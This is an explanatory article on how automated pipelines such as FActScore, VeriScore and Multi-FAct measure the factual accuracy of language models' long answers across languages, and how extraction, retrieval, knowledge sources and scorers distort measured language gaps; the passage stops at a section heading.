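# Multilingual factuality evaluation: how automated pipelines work and what they show about accuracy across languages

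## How an automated factuality check works

Multilingual factuality evaluation measures how often a language model's statements are true and compares the results across languages. A language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that learns from large amounts of text to write answers to questions. A model that gives a correct date in English may give a wrong one in Bengali. Researchers call the difference in measured accuracy between English and another language the language gap. Researchers often find that English scores higher, but the size of the gap, and sometimes whether there is one, depends on how they measure accuracy.

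Human fact-checking is slow and expensive, so most factuality evaluation is automated. The usual method splits a long answer into short claims, checks each one against a reference text, and reports the share that the text supports. One language model, the subject model, writes the answers, and another, the scorer, judges the claims.

Both depend on how much text in a language was available for training. Languages with a lot of it, such as English and German, are called high-resource, and those with little are called low-resource. The label has little to do with the number of speakers. Bengali has more than 200 million native speakers, well over twice as many as German, but far less text online.

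### Why a long answer has no answer key

If the question is when the film director Satyajit Ray was born, a program can check the reply by comparing it with "1921". A biography of Ray has no single correct text to compare it with, since two good biographies may not share a single sentence.

A long answer is also rarely all right or all wrong. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that the average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of sentences mixed correct and unsupported information. Some earlier researchers had tried a "partly supported" label, but annotators apply it inconsistently. Others had failed any text that contained an error, which gives a biography with one error the same zero as one that is mostly invented.

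Min and colleagues used a smaller unit, the atomic fact, which is a short statement that carries one piece of information. A checker can usually judge it with a yes or no. They also asked whether a particular source that the user trusts supports the statement, instead of whether it is true in general.

### The four components

The first step is claim extraction, in which the program splits the answer into sentences, shows a language model (originally InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022) worked examples, and asks it to break each sentence into independent facts. There is no natural size for a fact, and human annotators who reviewed InstructGPT's lists split its facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that the splitting has no clear end. For example, a sentence about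 plastic bag bans in California and New York yields two claims, but it could be split further to include "California exists".

The retriever then picks the passages most likely to confirm or refute each fact. In the original set-up, it returns five passages of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, all from the Wikipedia page of the person being described. Retrieval is a weak point even in English. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts by their ChatGPT-based scorer, and in 70% of them the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the fact. Some facts can only be checked against the whole page. For example, confirming that an actor did not appear in a film requires reading the entire filmography.

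The knowledge source is the text that the retriever searches, by default a copy of English Wikipedia from 1 April 2023. A true fact that is missing from the source counts against the model. To see how often this happens, Min and colleagues took 30 ChatGPT statements about little-known people, none of them supported by Wikipedia, and searched the rest of the web. They found support for three. This low number is reassuring, but the sample was small and included only English statements about people who had English Wikipedia pages.

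Last comes the scorer. It receives the passages, the atomic fact and the question "True or False?", and its reply becomes the verdict.

### The formula and the length penalty

The score of one answer is a fraction, and the score of a subject model is the average of those fractions:

f(y) = atomic facts in answer y that the source supports ÷ all atomic facts in answer y

FActScore = the mean of f(y) over all the answers the model gave

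The mean excludes requests the model declined. The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the metric, makes the same assumptions. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet them fairly well, although equal weighting means a wrong profession lowers the score only as much as a wrong release date for a minor film.

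The code that Min (2023) released adds a penalty for answers with few facts, which is not in the published formula. If an answer has n facts and n is no larger than a threshold γ, the code multiplies its score by exp(1 − γ/n). According to the *FActScore* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, γ is 10 by default, or roughly two sentences, and setting it to 0 turns the penalty off. At the default setting, an answer with five facts loses 63% of its score. The program outputs the score with and without the penalty, so anyone comparing two studies has to check which score each one reports.

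### How well it matched human judgment in English

Min and colleagues validated the method on biographies of 183 people from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. They chose the people evenly from 20 groups, defined by how well known the person was and by region of the world. InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI (which searches the web before it answers) each wrote a biography of every person. Annotators corrected the lists of atomic facts and checked every fact against English Wikipedia, at about $4 per biography. When two annotators checked the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system.

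The researchers then ran automatic versions on the same biographies. The two they recommend both use retrieval. One uses ChatGPT as the scorer. The other uses a small version of LLaMA, Meta's open model, and adds a second test that hides each word of the fact in turn and measures how well it can be predicted from text in the source. In this version, a fact must pass both tests.

| Subject model | Facts per answer | Human score | ChatGPT as scorer | LLaMA with second test |
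|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 42.5% | 47.6% | 41.1% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 58.3% | 65.1% | 58.7% |
| PerplexityAI | 40.8 | 71.5% | 72.3% | 61.6% |

The paper's headline error of below 2% holds only with the better scorer for each subject model, and identifying that scorer requires human labels. With the wrong scorer, the error can reach almost 10 points. Both scorers rank the three systems correctly, and their scores had a correlation of 0.99 across a larger set of 13 subject models. However, the scores can still be far apart. In the results on the PyPI page, the same GPT-4 biographies score 73.1% with one scorer and 59.9% with the other. A FActScore is therefore good for ranking models under the same scorer but is a poor absolute measure.

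The average also hides errors in judging individual facts. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately than LLaMA, but its overall scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT were further off because most of its mistakes were passing facts it should have failed. LLaMA's mistakes largely cancelled out, but they may not do so in another language.

All of these subject models date from 2022 and 2023, and their scores are weak evidence about current models. ChatGPT's score also varied with fame, falling from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. A comparison of languages that doesn't control for how well known the people are will also reflect this effect.

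### What the number leaves out

FActScore measures precision, the share of a model's statements that the source supports. It does not measure recall, which is how much of the expected content the answer includes. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never mentions how she got back into the line of succession and became queen. A model can also raise its score by declining hard requests, as ChatGPT did for 14% of the people it was asked about, or by writing less. Alpaca 65B, an open model from 2023, produced 17 facts per biography, while GPT-4 produced 61. The advice is therefore to publish the share of requests answered and the average number of facts beside every score.

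Factuality is agreement with the facts of the world. People often confuse it with faithfulness, which is agreement with a text that the model was given. If a newspaper article wrongly puts Ray's birth in 1931 and a model repeats the date in a summary, the summary is faithful but not factual. If the model silently corrects the date to 1921, the summary becomes factual but is no longer faithful to the article. An automated check is meant to measure factuality, but it does so by testing whether a claim agrees with retrieved passages. Its score therefore measures factuality only as far as those passages are correct and complete, which varies a great deal between languages.

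### One biography, in English and in Bengali

Suppose a model writes, "Satyajit Ray was an Indian film director, born in Calcutta in 1921. His first film, *Pather Panchali*, won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. He received an honorary Academy Award in 1992 and died in Mumbai." A reasonable split of this passage gives eight atomic facts.

| Atomic fact | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Ray was Indian. | Supported |
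| Ray was a film director. | Supported |
| Ray was born in Calcutta. | Supported |
| Ray was born in 1921. | Supported |
| *Pather Panchali* was Ray's first film. | Supported |
| *Pather Panchali* won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. | Not supported (it won a different prize there) |
| Ray received an honorary Academy Award in 1992. | Supported |
| Ray died in Mumbai. | Not supported (he died in Calcutta) |

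The score is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%. The default length penalty lowers it to 58%, because the response has eight facts and the penalty applies below ten. If the model had stopped after its first sentence, it would have scored 100% without the penalty and 22% with it.

If the model wrote the same three sentences in Bengali, with the same two mistakes, an accurate check would again return 75%. Min's code may well return a different score, and reading the code shows where the errors would occur.

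Claim extraction starts with a sentence splitter for English, which looks for full stops. Bengali sentences end in a vertical stroke, so the language model may receive the whole biography as one long sentence. The worked examples in its prompt are also all in English. Bengali often drops pronouns, and its polite pronoun *tini* means both "he" and "she", so an extracted fact may not show who died in Mumbai. Even a harmless difference in splitting changes the score. If the extractor keeps "born in Calcutta in 1921" as one fact, five of seven facts are supported and the score is 71%.

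The retriever has to match a claim in Bengali script with passages in English, and the two share no letters. Its underlying model, T5, was trained mostly on English. For a true claim about Cannes, it may return five passages about Ray's childhood, which makes the claim look unsupported. This problem isn't visible when the page is very short, because five passages cover all of it.

The knowledge source is excellent for Ray, who has a long article in English Wikipedia. A poet known mainly in Sylhet may have a page in Bengali Wikipedia and none in English. Switching to Bengali Wikipedia helps with the poet, but that edition has only a small fraction as many articles as the English one, so it will lack pages on other people.

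The scorer must recognise the Bengali spelling of Calcutta in an English passage and then answer in English. If ChatGPT's reply contains neither "true" nor "false", the code looks for four English words ("not", "cannot", "unknown" and "information") and records the fact as supported if it finds none of them. If the scorer answered in Bengali, the code would therefore record every fact as supported, including the one about the Palme d'Or, and the biography would score 100% before the length penalty.

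These faults can raise or lower a score, so the Bengali score could be well above or well below the English one even if the two biographies are equally accurate. Native speakers have since measured failures at each stage in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali.

### Translate the answer, or check it where it stands

Researchers check non-English answers in two basic ways. In translate-then-verify, they translate the answer into English and run the English check. In native verification, they check the answer in its own language against a source in that language.

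Translating answers into English lets a pipeline use the same extractor, source and scorer for every language. This method assumes that translation preserves every claim, including false ones. A translator that garbles a name introduces an error, while a language model used for translation might correct a false claim about where Ray died. The method also assumes that the English source covers what the answer discusses.

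The second assumption is weaker than the first for people who are known mainly locally. *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared English Wikipedia biographies of 300 women with the French, Chinese or Azerbaijani biographies of the same women. The English page fully covered only 13.9% of the claims on the other page. Almost half had no counterpart on the English page, and an automatic classifier marked 11.4% as conflicting with it. A model that reproduced the Azerbaijani page word for word could therefore score very low against English Wikipedia because of the choice of source alone, even with a perfect translation. The researchers chose women whose non-English page was richer, so the 13.9% figure is not an estimate for Wikipedia as a whole.

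Native verification credits such local knowledge, but it assumes that the extractor, retriever and scorer work as well in Azerbaijani as in English, and that the two sources are about equally complete. When those assumptions fail, the measured gap combines the subject model's weakness with that of the tools, and the score alone can't be used to separate them. Neither design seems clearly better to me in general. The choice depends on which design's assumptions hold up better for the languages and topics being tested.

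### Improvements since 2023

The most visible change is in the source of evidence. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, sends each claim to Google Search. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE used GPT-3.5 as its language model and introduced F1@K, a measure that adds recall to precision. K is the number of supported facts that a full answer should contain. Recall is the number of supported facts divided by K, capped at 1, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If K is 12, the Ray biography has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.5 and an F1@K of 0.6. Including recall can change how models rank. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in SAFE's tests, 92.8%, but its F1@64 was only 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

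Web search may matter less than expected, at least for well-documented subjects. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia retriever on SAFE's set of topics. The counts of supported claims correlated at 0.93 with those from the original Google-based version, and the counts of unsupported claims at 0.82.

Other work focused on extracting claims. SAFE reuses FActScore's instructions for splitting text, which turn everything into a claim, even "3.2 is a number". VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state, and uses the neighbouring sentences to replace pronouns with what they refer to. In *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), three people compared its lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgments. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, running it with GPT-5.

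The same researchers had people check 320 claims against Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted under 3%, and were inconclusive for the rest. VeriScore combines contradicted and inconclusive claims into one category, so a claim marked "unsupported" is usually inconclusive and rarely shown to be false. Inconclusive results are likely to be more common in languages with few web pages, regardless of how accurate the model is.

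Claimify, a method by Metropolitansky and Larson at Microsoft Research, first keeps the verifiable part of each sentence, then uses the context to resolve ambiguity, and finally splits the sentence into claims. If readers would probably not agree on what a sentence means, Claimify drops it. It dropped between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences for this reason, depending on the language model it used.

In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) question whether splitting is needed so often. Their system draws a graph of the entities in a sentence and the factual links between them. If the graph is compact and connected, the system checks the sentence whole. Otherwise it checks the links one by one and searches again for those that remain uncertain. With GPT-4o-mini, it checked about 18 sentences per answer, while VeriScore checked 34 claims and SAFE checked 94.

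ElementCheck's gain in accuracy over VeriScore is narrower than its gain in cost. On 2,468 sentences that both systems covered, ElementCheck was better at sorting claims into supported, refuted and undecided (57% against 52%, with each category weighted equally). Both scored about 74% at separating supported claims from unsupported ones, the distinction FActScore is based on, where guessing would score 50%. Results with four larger or newer models were not dramatically better than those with GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so automated checking of long answers is still error-prone, even in English.

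Evidence from other languages is thin. Song, Kim and Iyyer note that SAFE's evaluation used only FActScore's biographies, which are in English, and ElementCheck's main experiments include no test in another language. VeriScore and Claimify also began as tools for English. Song, Chen and colleagues later adapted both, along with FActScore's extractor, to produce English claims from French, Chinese and Azerbaijani sentences, with GPT-5.1 doing the work. They scored the output against human lists, counting only exact matches in meaning:

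| Extractor | English | French | Chinese | Azerbaijani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 27.8 | 35.2 | 26.3 | 39.5 |
| VeriScore | 46.9 | 52.9 | 42.9 | 55.1 |
| Claimify | 72.4 | 73.6 | 71.9 | 66.8 |

Claimify's lead is probably due in part to the test, because the annotators worked from machine-written drafts that seem to have come from a Claimify-style extractor. Claimify scores about six points lower in Azerbaijani than in English, while the two older extractors score higher in Azerbaijani. So with a recent model, extraction does not necessarily get worse as a language's resources shrink. But the test used only 100 sentences for each language other than English, and it did not cover the retriever or the scorer. Many languages lack even this much test data. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) reports a lack of large, high-quality resources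 for detecting and evaluating claims in those two languages, though both have far more text available than most.

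## Multi-FAct: translating biographies into English and checking them there

*Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024), from KAIST in South Korea, was an early test of translate-then-verify. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write biographies of national leaders in nine languages, then translated the biographies into English and checked them against English Wikipedia. They concluded that English has a consistent advantage in both accuracy and the number of facts. Their scores support the claim about the number of facts much better than the claim about accuracy.

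### From a name to a score

The subjects are the leaders of 80 countries in 2015, with 20 each from Africa, America, Asia and Europe. "America" covers North and South America, Australia and New Zealand. The leaders held different offices. Germany's entry is its president, Joachim Gauck, while Britain's is its prime minister, David Cameron. Some are therefore much better known than others, but the same 80 people appear in every language, so this distorts comparisons between countries more than between languages.

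Multi-FAct gives the model being tested the prompt "Write a biography of" and a person's name, in English, German, French, Spanish, Arabic, Swahili, Chinese, Korean or Bengali. GPT-4 translated the prompt, and native speakers checked its wording and the spelling of each name in the local script. GPT-3.5 then translates the biography into English.

After translation, the pipeline follows FActScore but uses a free model instead of the paid ones. Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, splits the translation into atomic facts and checks each one against passages from the person's English Wikipedia article. Each fact must also pass FActScore's word-prediction test, which a separate "nonparametric" model runs.

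Shafayat and colleagues translate the biographies because Wikipedia editions differ in size and scope, so scores based on different editions would be hard to compare. They also do it because the retrieval and word-prediction tools work best in English.

Multi-FAct also tested GPT-3.5 on extracting facts directly from French and Korean text, without translating it first. Korean speakers found the Korean facts reasonably good. But neither language had a nonparametric model, and without one the scores matched human judgments less closely. Extracting facts from Korean text also cost more, because models break it into more tokens, and no small open model at the time could extract facts in such varied languages.

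They chose GPT-3.5 over Google Translate because Google Translate did not keep a person's gender consistent through a whole text.

### Testing the pipeline on translated biographies

To validate the pipeline, the researchers took ChatGPT biographies that Min's annotators had already labelled fact by fact in English, had GPT-4 translate them into the other eight languages, and ran the pipeline on the translations. If translation leaves the facts unchanged, the pipeline's score should match the annotators' score, about 59%, in every language.

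The pipeline's scores came close to the human ones. The two correlated at 0.80 to 0.84, depending on the language, and the average error across the eight languages was under half a percentage point. That average makes the pipeline look slightly more accurate than it is, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The pipeline scored Swahili 1.6 points too high and Chinese 2.9 points too low.

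This accuracy depends on using both tests together. With retrieval and Mistral alone, the scores were 15 to 18 points too high, and with word prediction alone they were 10 to 15 points too high. Accuracy also depends on the translator. When the researchers switched to Google Translate, the average error rose to 3.8 points and the Chinese score was 8.8 points too low, while the French score barely changed. Two studies of the same answers could therefore report quite different gaps between Chinese and French if they used different translators.

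This test shows that little is lost when English text is translated into another language and back. Its main weakness is that all its texts began as English, while the study's real inputs were composed in other languages. GPT-4 is a good translator, and its Bengali version of an English biography probably keeps the English order of ideas and spells names in a standard way, which makes it easy to translate back. A biography that a model composes in Bengali may be much messier. Shafayat and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 struggled to write coherent Bengali at all. A translator could garble such a text or silently correct its mistakes, and this test would not detect either problem.

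### English has more correct facts, but not a higher share of them

The table below gives GPT-4's average scores. A score of 0.615 means that English Wikipedia supported 61.5% of the facts. The last column gives the pipeline's error in the validation test, and a plus sign means the pipeline scored that language too high. The English error comes from the paper's first version, which used a slightly different set of biographies.

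| Language | GPT-4's mean score | Standard deviation | Error in validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.633 | 0.087 | +0.012 |
| German | 0.627 | 0.094 | +0.013 |
| Swahili | 0.619 | 0.096 | +0.016 |
| English | 0.615 | 0.086 | +0.011 |
| French | 0.613 | 0.110 | +0.013 |
| Bengali | 0.582 | 0.149 | −0.022 |
| Arabic | 0.515 | 0.167 | −0.028 |
| Korean | 0.487 | 0.208 | −0.006 |
| Chinese | 0.487 | 0.230 | −0.029 |

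English ranks fourth, but the top five languages are within 0.02 of one another. With only 80 biographies per language, a difference that small could easily be chance, so they are best treated as tied. Arabic, Korean and Chinese score 0.10 to 0.13 below English, roughly five standard errors, which is far too much to be chance. GPT-4 therefore scored lower in some languages than in English, but English had no general advantage in accuracy.

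Correcting for the validation errors shrinks the gap further. The pipeline scored all five languages in Latin script slightly too high and the other four too low. The correction brings Bengali level with English, at about 0.60, and cuts the Chinese deficit from 0.128 to about 0.09. It is rough, because the errors come from translated texts and the pipeline's scores vary a little from run to run. Still, it suggests the tools produced a noticeable part of the gap.

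English does lead clearly in the number of correct facts, because its biographies are longer. The prompt doesn't specify a length, and GPT-4 wrote short biographies in Bengali, so they contained fewer correct facts than the English ones even though the share of correct facts was similar. Suppose a model writes 50 facts in English and 25 in Swahili, at the scores in the table. The English biography would contain about 31 correct facts and the Swahili one about 15, but their FActScores would be nearly the same. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* reports a similar pattern across 30 languages. Answers in higher-resource languages were longer and contained more false material in total, but the rate per unit of length did not correlate with a language's resources.

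The facts also differ in how specific they are. In English, GPT-4 wrote that Park Geun-hye, a former president of South Korea, studied electrical engineering at Sogang University in Seoul and later went to the University of Grenoble. In Korean, it wrote only that she had studied in France. Vague claims are harder to get wrong, so a model that writes vaguely in a language can score well there while telling the reader less. This may partly explain why Swahili scores so well, though the study doesn't measure how specific the facts are. Shafayat and colleagues recommend looking at the number of correct facts alongside the score, which changes the conclusion on their own data.

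### The ranking changes with the model

An appendix to the paper has scores for other models on the same task. Six of them are below.

| Language | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemini 1.0 Pro | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Spanish | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| German | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
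| French | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Swahili | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Bengali | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Arabic | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Korean | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Chinese | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The appendix covers eight models, the six already mentioned plus GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku. English alone ranks first for only two of them, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. For GPT-4o mini, English ranks fifth, 0.11 behind Swahili.

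The size of the gap varies between models even more than the ranking does. Bengali scores 0.44 below English for Claude 3 Sonnet, 0.04 below for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and level with English for GPT-4o, so how much accuracy a Bengali speaker loses depends on the model. Answer length also varies widely between models and languages, and the scores aren't adjusted for it. A score of 0.18 could come from refusals, from biographies of the wrong person, or from ordinary errors scattered through the text.

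These models date from 2023 and 2024, and their accuracy levels are no longer current. In an OpenAI chart, seven models from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 series, all without web access, have hallucination rates between 3.7% and 37.7% on FActScore. The chart doesn't break these rates down by language, so it can't show whether the gaps between languages narrowed as the rates fell.

### Are names in other scripts the problem?

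With seven of the eight models, every language in Latin script scores higher than every language in another script. With the eighth, GPT-4o, Bengali ties with English and French. The amount of training text doesn't explain this pattern well, because Swahili has far less of it than Chinese but scores higher with every model.

Names are a possible cause. A Swahili prompt can use the English spelling of "Ollanta Humala", but a Chinese prompt uses characters that imitate the sound, which the model has to connect with the president of Peru. GPT-4 failed to do so and described Ollantaytambo, a Peruvian archaeological site. When asked in Chinese about Sushil Koirala of Nepal, it answered that no famous person had that name, then made up a biography of an Indian, with a disclaimer. In Korean it sometimes denied that the person was known and supplied a blank template, whereas it never refused in English.

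The spread of the scores fits this explanation. A biography of the wrong person gets almost everything wrong, so a few such failures would lower the average and greatly increase the standard deviation. If three-quarters of the Chinese biographies were as accurate as the English ones and the rest scored about 0.10, the mean would be 0.49 and the standard deviation 0.24, close to the actual 0.487 and 0.230. Other mixtures would fit too, so this is only suggestive. But if it is roughly right, most of GPT-4's Chinese biographies were about as accurate as its English ones, and its problem in Chinese was largely failing to recognise whom the prompt was about.

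Shafayat and colleagues did not isolate the effect of script, so the explanation remains a hypothesis for their data. Later researchers have tested parts of it on other tasks with smaller open models.

*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on short questions about 2,619 facts in 17 languages and on translating the names in those facts. Across pairs of languages, success at translating the subject's name correlated above 0.7 with recalling the same fact correctly in both languages. Accuracy also rose substantially when the researchers put the English name into the prompt, especially in models trained mainly on English. This is more convincing evidence than the correlation, which could just mean that a model good at one task in a language is good at others.

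Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of script more directly in *Same Entity, Different Script*. They asked models whether two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, belong to the same person, and changed only the script of the names. With questions in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised matching pairs 35.1% of the time when the names were in Latin letters and 8.5% when they were in Devanagari, Marathi's usual script. In a second experiment, with Malayalam, the figures were 48.8% and 5.3%. In both experiments the model almost never mistook two different people for one.

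They also found that the model could often tell matching pairs from non-matching ones in Devanagari but answered yes too rarely. Adding a fixed number to its "yes" score raised its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs) from 0.525 to 0.879. Converting the names to Latin letters by automatic rules did not reliably improve results, but using the established Latin spelling did, so a familiar spelling seems to matter at least as much as the alphabet.

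*Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing English names in English prompts with Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese ones typically changed accuracy by only about one percentage point. This suggests that a name's foreign origin does little harm by itself. But the result is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because recall in that task depended mainly on the surrounding context, and all the names were in Latin letters, which leaves the question of script open.

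The name hypothesis looks plausible enough to justify a simple, direct test, which would repeat the Chinese and Korean prompts with the Latin spelling in brackets after each name. If the scores then rose to near the English level, names would account for most of the gap.

### The geographic results are weaker than they look

Shafayat and colleagues also report a Western bias, meaning that GPT-4 is more accurate about American and European leaders whatever language it writes in. Averaging their figures over the nine languages gives 0.594 for America, 0.576 for Europe, 0.566 for Africa and 0.565 for Asia. America scores highest in six languages, Europe in Bengali and Chinese, and Africa in Swahili.

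The scores lean only slightly in the direction Multi-FAct reports. In English, the best and worst continents are 0.025 apart, which is within the range of chance with only 20 leaders per continent. Europe has the lowest score of the four in French and ties for lowest in English. "Western" is also a loose description of the American group, since 16 of its 20 leaders governed countries in Latin America or the Caribbean.

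Multi-FAct also lists the 20 highest-scoring leaders in each language, and most of them came from America and Europe. The Arabic list was an exception, with the most leaders from Africa and the second most from America. These lists confirm the earlier finding less than they seem to, because they reuse the same scores.

There are also signs of a local advantage. The Chinese biographies contained the most correct facts when their subjects were from East Asia, and the English ones tended to contain more when their subjects were from North America. But the study covers only three East Asian leaders (Xi Jinping, Shinzo Abe and Park Geun-hye) and two North American ones (Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau), which is too few to separate the effect of the region from that of the individuals. The researchers warn that one leader per country is a small sample, and that leaders who spent longer in office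 have more written about them.

Swahili's average score is close to those of English, Spanish, French and German. Those four languages also tend to score high and low on the same leaders, but Swahili follows that pattern much less closely. GPT-4 may be accurate about different leaders in Swahili, or write about them at different lengths, and neither difference can be seen from an average.

### Replacing English Wikipedia with other editions

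The pipeline checks every biography against English Wikipedia, which Shafayat and colleagues list as a limitation because that edition has its own Western bias. They therefore tested whether other editions could replace it, translating the non-English articles into English and using them as the knowledge source without changing the rest of the pipeline.

This works better with longer articles, because true facts missing from the source count against the subject model. To favor the other editions, the researchers sampled people from each one and kept the 100 who had the longest articles there and also had an English page. Even for these people, the English article was far longer.

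| Edition | Mean length after translation (words) | Mean length of the English article on the same person (words) |
|---|---|---|
| German | 3,519 | 5,724 |
| French | 3,617 | 6,570 |
| Chinese | 2,879 | 4,938 |
| Bengali | 2,772 | 5,830 |
| Korean | 1,521 | 5,144 |
| Swahili | 866 | 5,003 |

Multi-FAct concludes that another Wikipedia edition can replace the English one if it is comprehensive enough. The German edition may be comprehensive enough for well-known people, but the Swahili edition, whose longest articles average under 900 words, probably isn't. Combining several translated editions helps, since one often covers what another leaves out.

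This would be most valuable for people with a thin English page or none, such as the poet from Sylhet, but the experiment doesn't test it on them. Everyone in it has an English article, and most are famous politicians, religious figures, athletes or singers. The experiment shows that the substitute can work where it is least needed, but the editions may contain much less about obscure people.

Combining editions also raises the question of what to do when articles disagree, which the researchers left unsolved. If one edition gives a false date, a model that gives the same date may have its claim counted as supported, which raises its score. Song and colleagues, who also found such conflicts, point out that a conflict may come from an error, from articles describing different moments in time, or from missing context. A pipeline that merges editions would need to tell these causes apart, because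 an outdated article can still be right about the year it describes.

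## Native speakers test the pipeline in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali

Multi-FAct's validation did not show how well the tools work on text that a model composes in another language. Vu, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) tested this in *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*. They had GPT-4 and Gemini Pro 1.0, a Google model from late 2023, write biographies in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali, and hired native speakers to check the facts. They then used their labels to test each component of the pipeline separately.

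Testing with native speakers revealed problems in every component of the pipeline, but the knowledge source mattered most. Bengali scored far below Spanish when people checked GPT-4's facts against Wikipedia pages in the same language, but the two languages scored the same when people could use the whole internet.

### What the two models wrote

Each model wrote 100 biographies per language. The researchers chose the people separately for each language, from several parts of the world and five levels of popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. Two annotators per language took a qualification test and a one-hour training session, then followed Min's guidelines. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 79.8 out of 100 in Spanish, 73.1 in Arabic and 80.2 in Bengali. This is high enough to use their labels as a standard, though the Arabic labels are a little less certain.

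The annotators first checked the facts against the person's own Wikipedia page in that language, and then against the whole of that edition.

| Language | Subject model | Relevant | Irrelevant | Declined | Facts per biography | Score, one page | Score, whole edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Gemini | 62 | 27 | 11 | 79.4 | 67.2 | 70.8 |
| Spanish | GPT-4 | 72 | 1 | 27 | 81.4 | 82.9 | 86.8 |
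| Arabic | Gemini | 61 | 37 | 2 | 70.9 | 59.3 | 61.8 |
| Arabic | GPT-4 | 63 | 8 | 29 | 61.8 | 74.3 | 78.1 |
| Bengali | Gemini | 60 | 40 | 0 | 58.9 | 58.8 | 60.6 |
| Bengali | GPT-4 | 68 | 29 | 3 | 46.4 | 72.0 | 74.5 |

The scores cover only relevant biographies, so they don't reflect how GPT-4 failed in each language. It wrote a relevant biography about as often in Bengali (68 times) as in Spanish (72 times). When it failed in Spanish, it almost always declined the request, but in Bengali it usually wrote something irrelevant. A biography of the wrong person is worse for a reader than no answer. If every irrelevant biography counted as zero, GPT-4's one-page score would be about 82 in Spanish and 50 in Bengali, and the gap would grow from 11 points to 31.

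GPT-4 also wrote much less in Bengali, with 46 facts per biography compared with 81 in Spanish. Multi-FAct found the same pattern in its own Bengali biographies.

### Splitting sentences into facts

To test claim extraction, the researchers ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemma 7B on 175 to 192 sentences per language and counted the models' errors. They had further trained Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, on 42,000 sentences and fact lists machine-translated from Min's English data.

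| Extractor | Spanish, errors per sentence | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Gemma with extra training | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Some of these errors are nearly harmless, such as leaving "He played for Real Madrid in 2010" as one fact instead of two. It is much worse if the extractor changes the club to Real Betis, because the pipeline then checks a claim that the subject model never made. GPT-3.5 made no errors of this kind in Spanish, 10 in Arabic and 19 in Bengali.

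The extra training seems to have helped Gemma a lot. In a small pilot, the version without it turned an Arabic sentence about a footballer's transfers into the same incomplete fact four times. After training, Gemma made fewer than half as many errors as GPT-3.5 in Bengali. The study has no error rates for the untrained version on the same sentences, so the exact gain from training is unknown.

Extraction is probably the easiest component to fix. A small model needed only machine-translated examples to perform consistently across the three languages. Song and colleagues' later results with GPT-5.1 also showed no general decline in languages with less text.

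### Finding the right passages

To test the retriever, Vu and colleagues translated Min's English facts and Wikipedia passages into eight languages. Min's English retriever had picked five passages for each fact, and they measured how many of those a multilingual retriever also picked. This measures agreement with another tool that also makes mistakes. The overlap was only 67.7% even in English, so the useful comparison is how far other languages fall below that figure.

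Most of the overlap figures fall only slightly. The overlap was 66.1% in Spanish, 63.4% in Arabic and 61.5% in Hindi, but 51.2% in Bengali. In the first version of the paper, Vu and colleagues also reported how often the five passages included the English retriever's top-ranked passage. That figure was 85.8% in English and 51.8% in Bengali.

These results are for a retriever that compares the meanings of texts, using a neural network trained on many languages. BM25, a much older method that matches words and needs little computing power, reached 61.8% in Bengali, over ten points better, and did about as well as the neural retriever in Spanish and Arabic. Using BM25 would therefore have removed most of the Bengali retrieval problem.

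### One Wikipedia page against the whole internet

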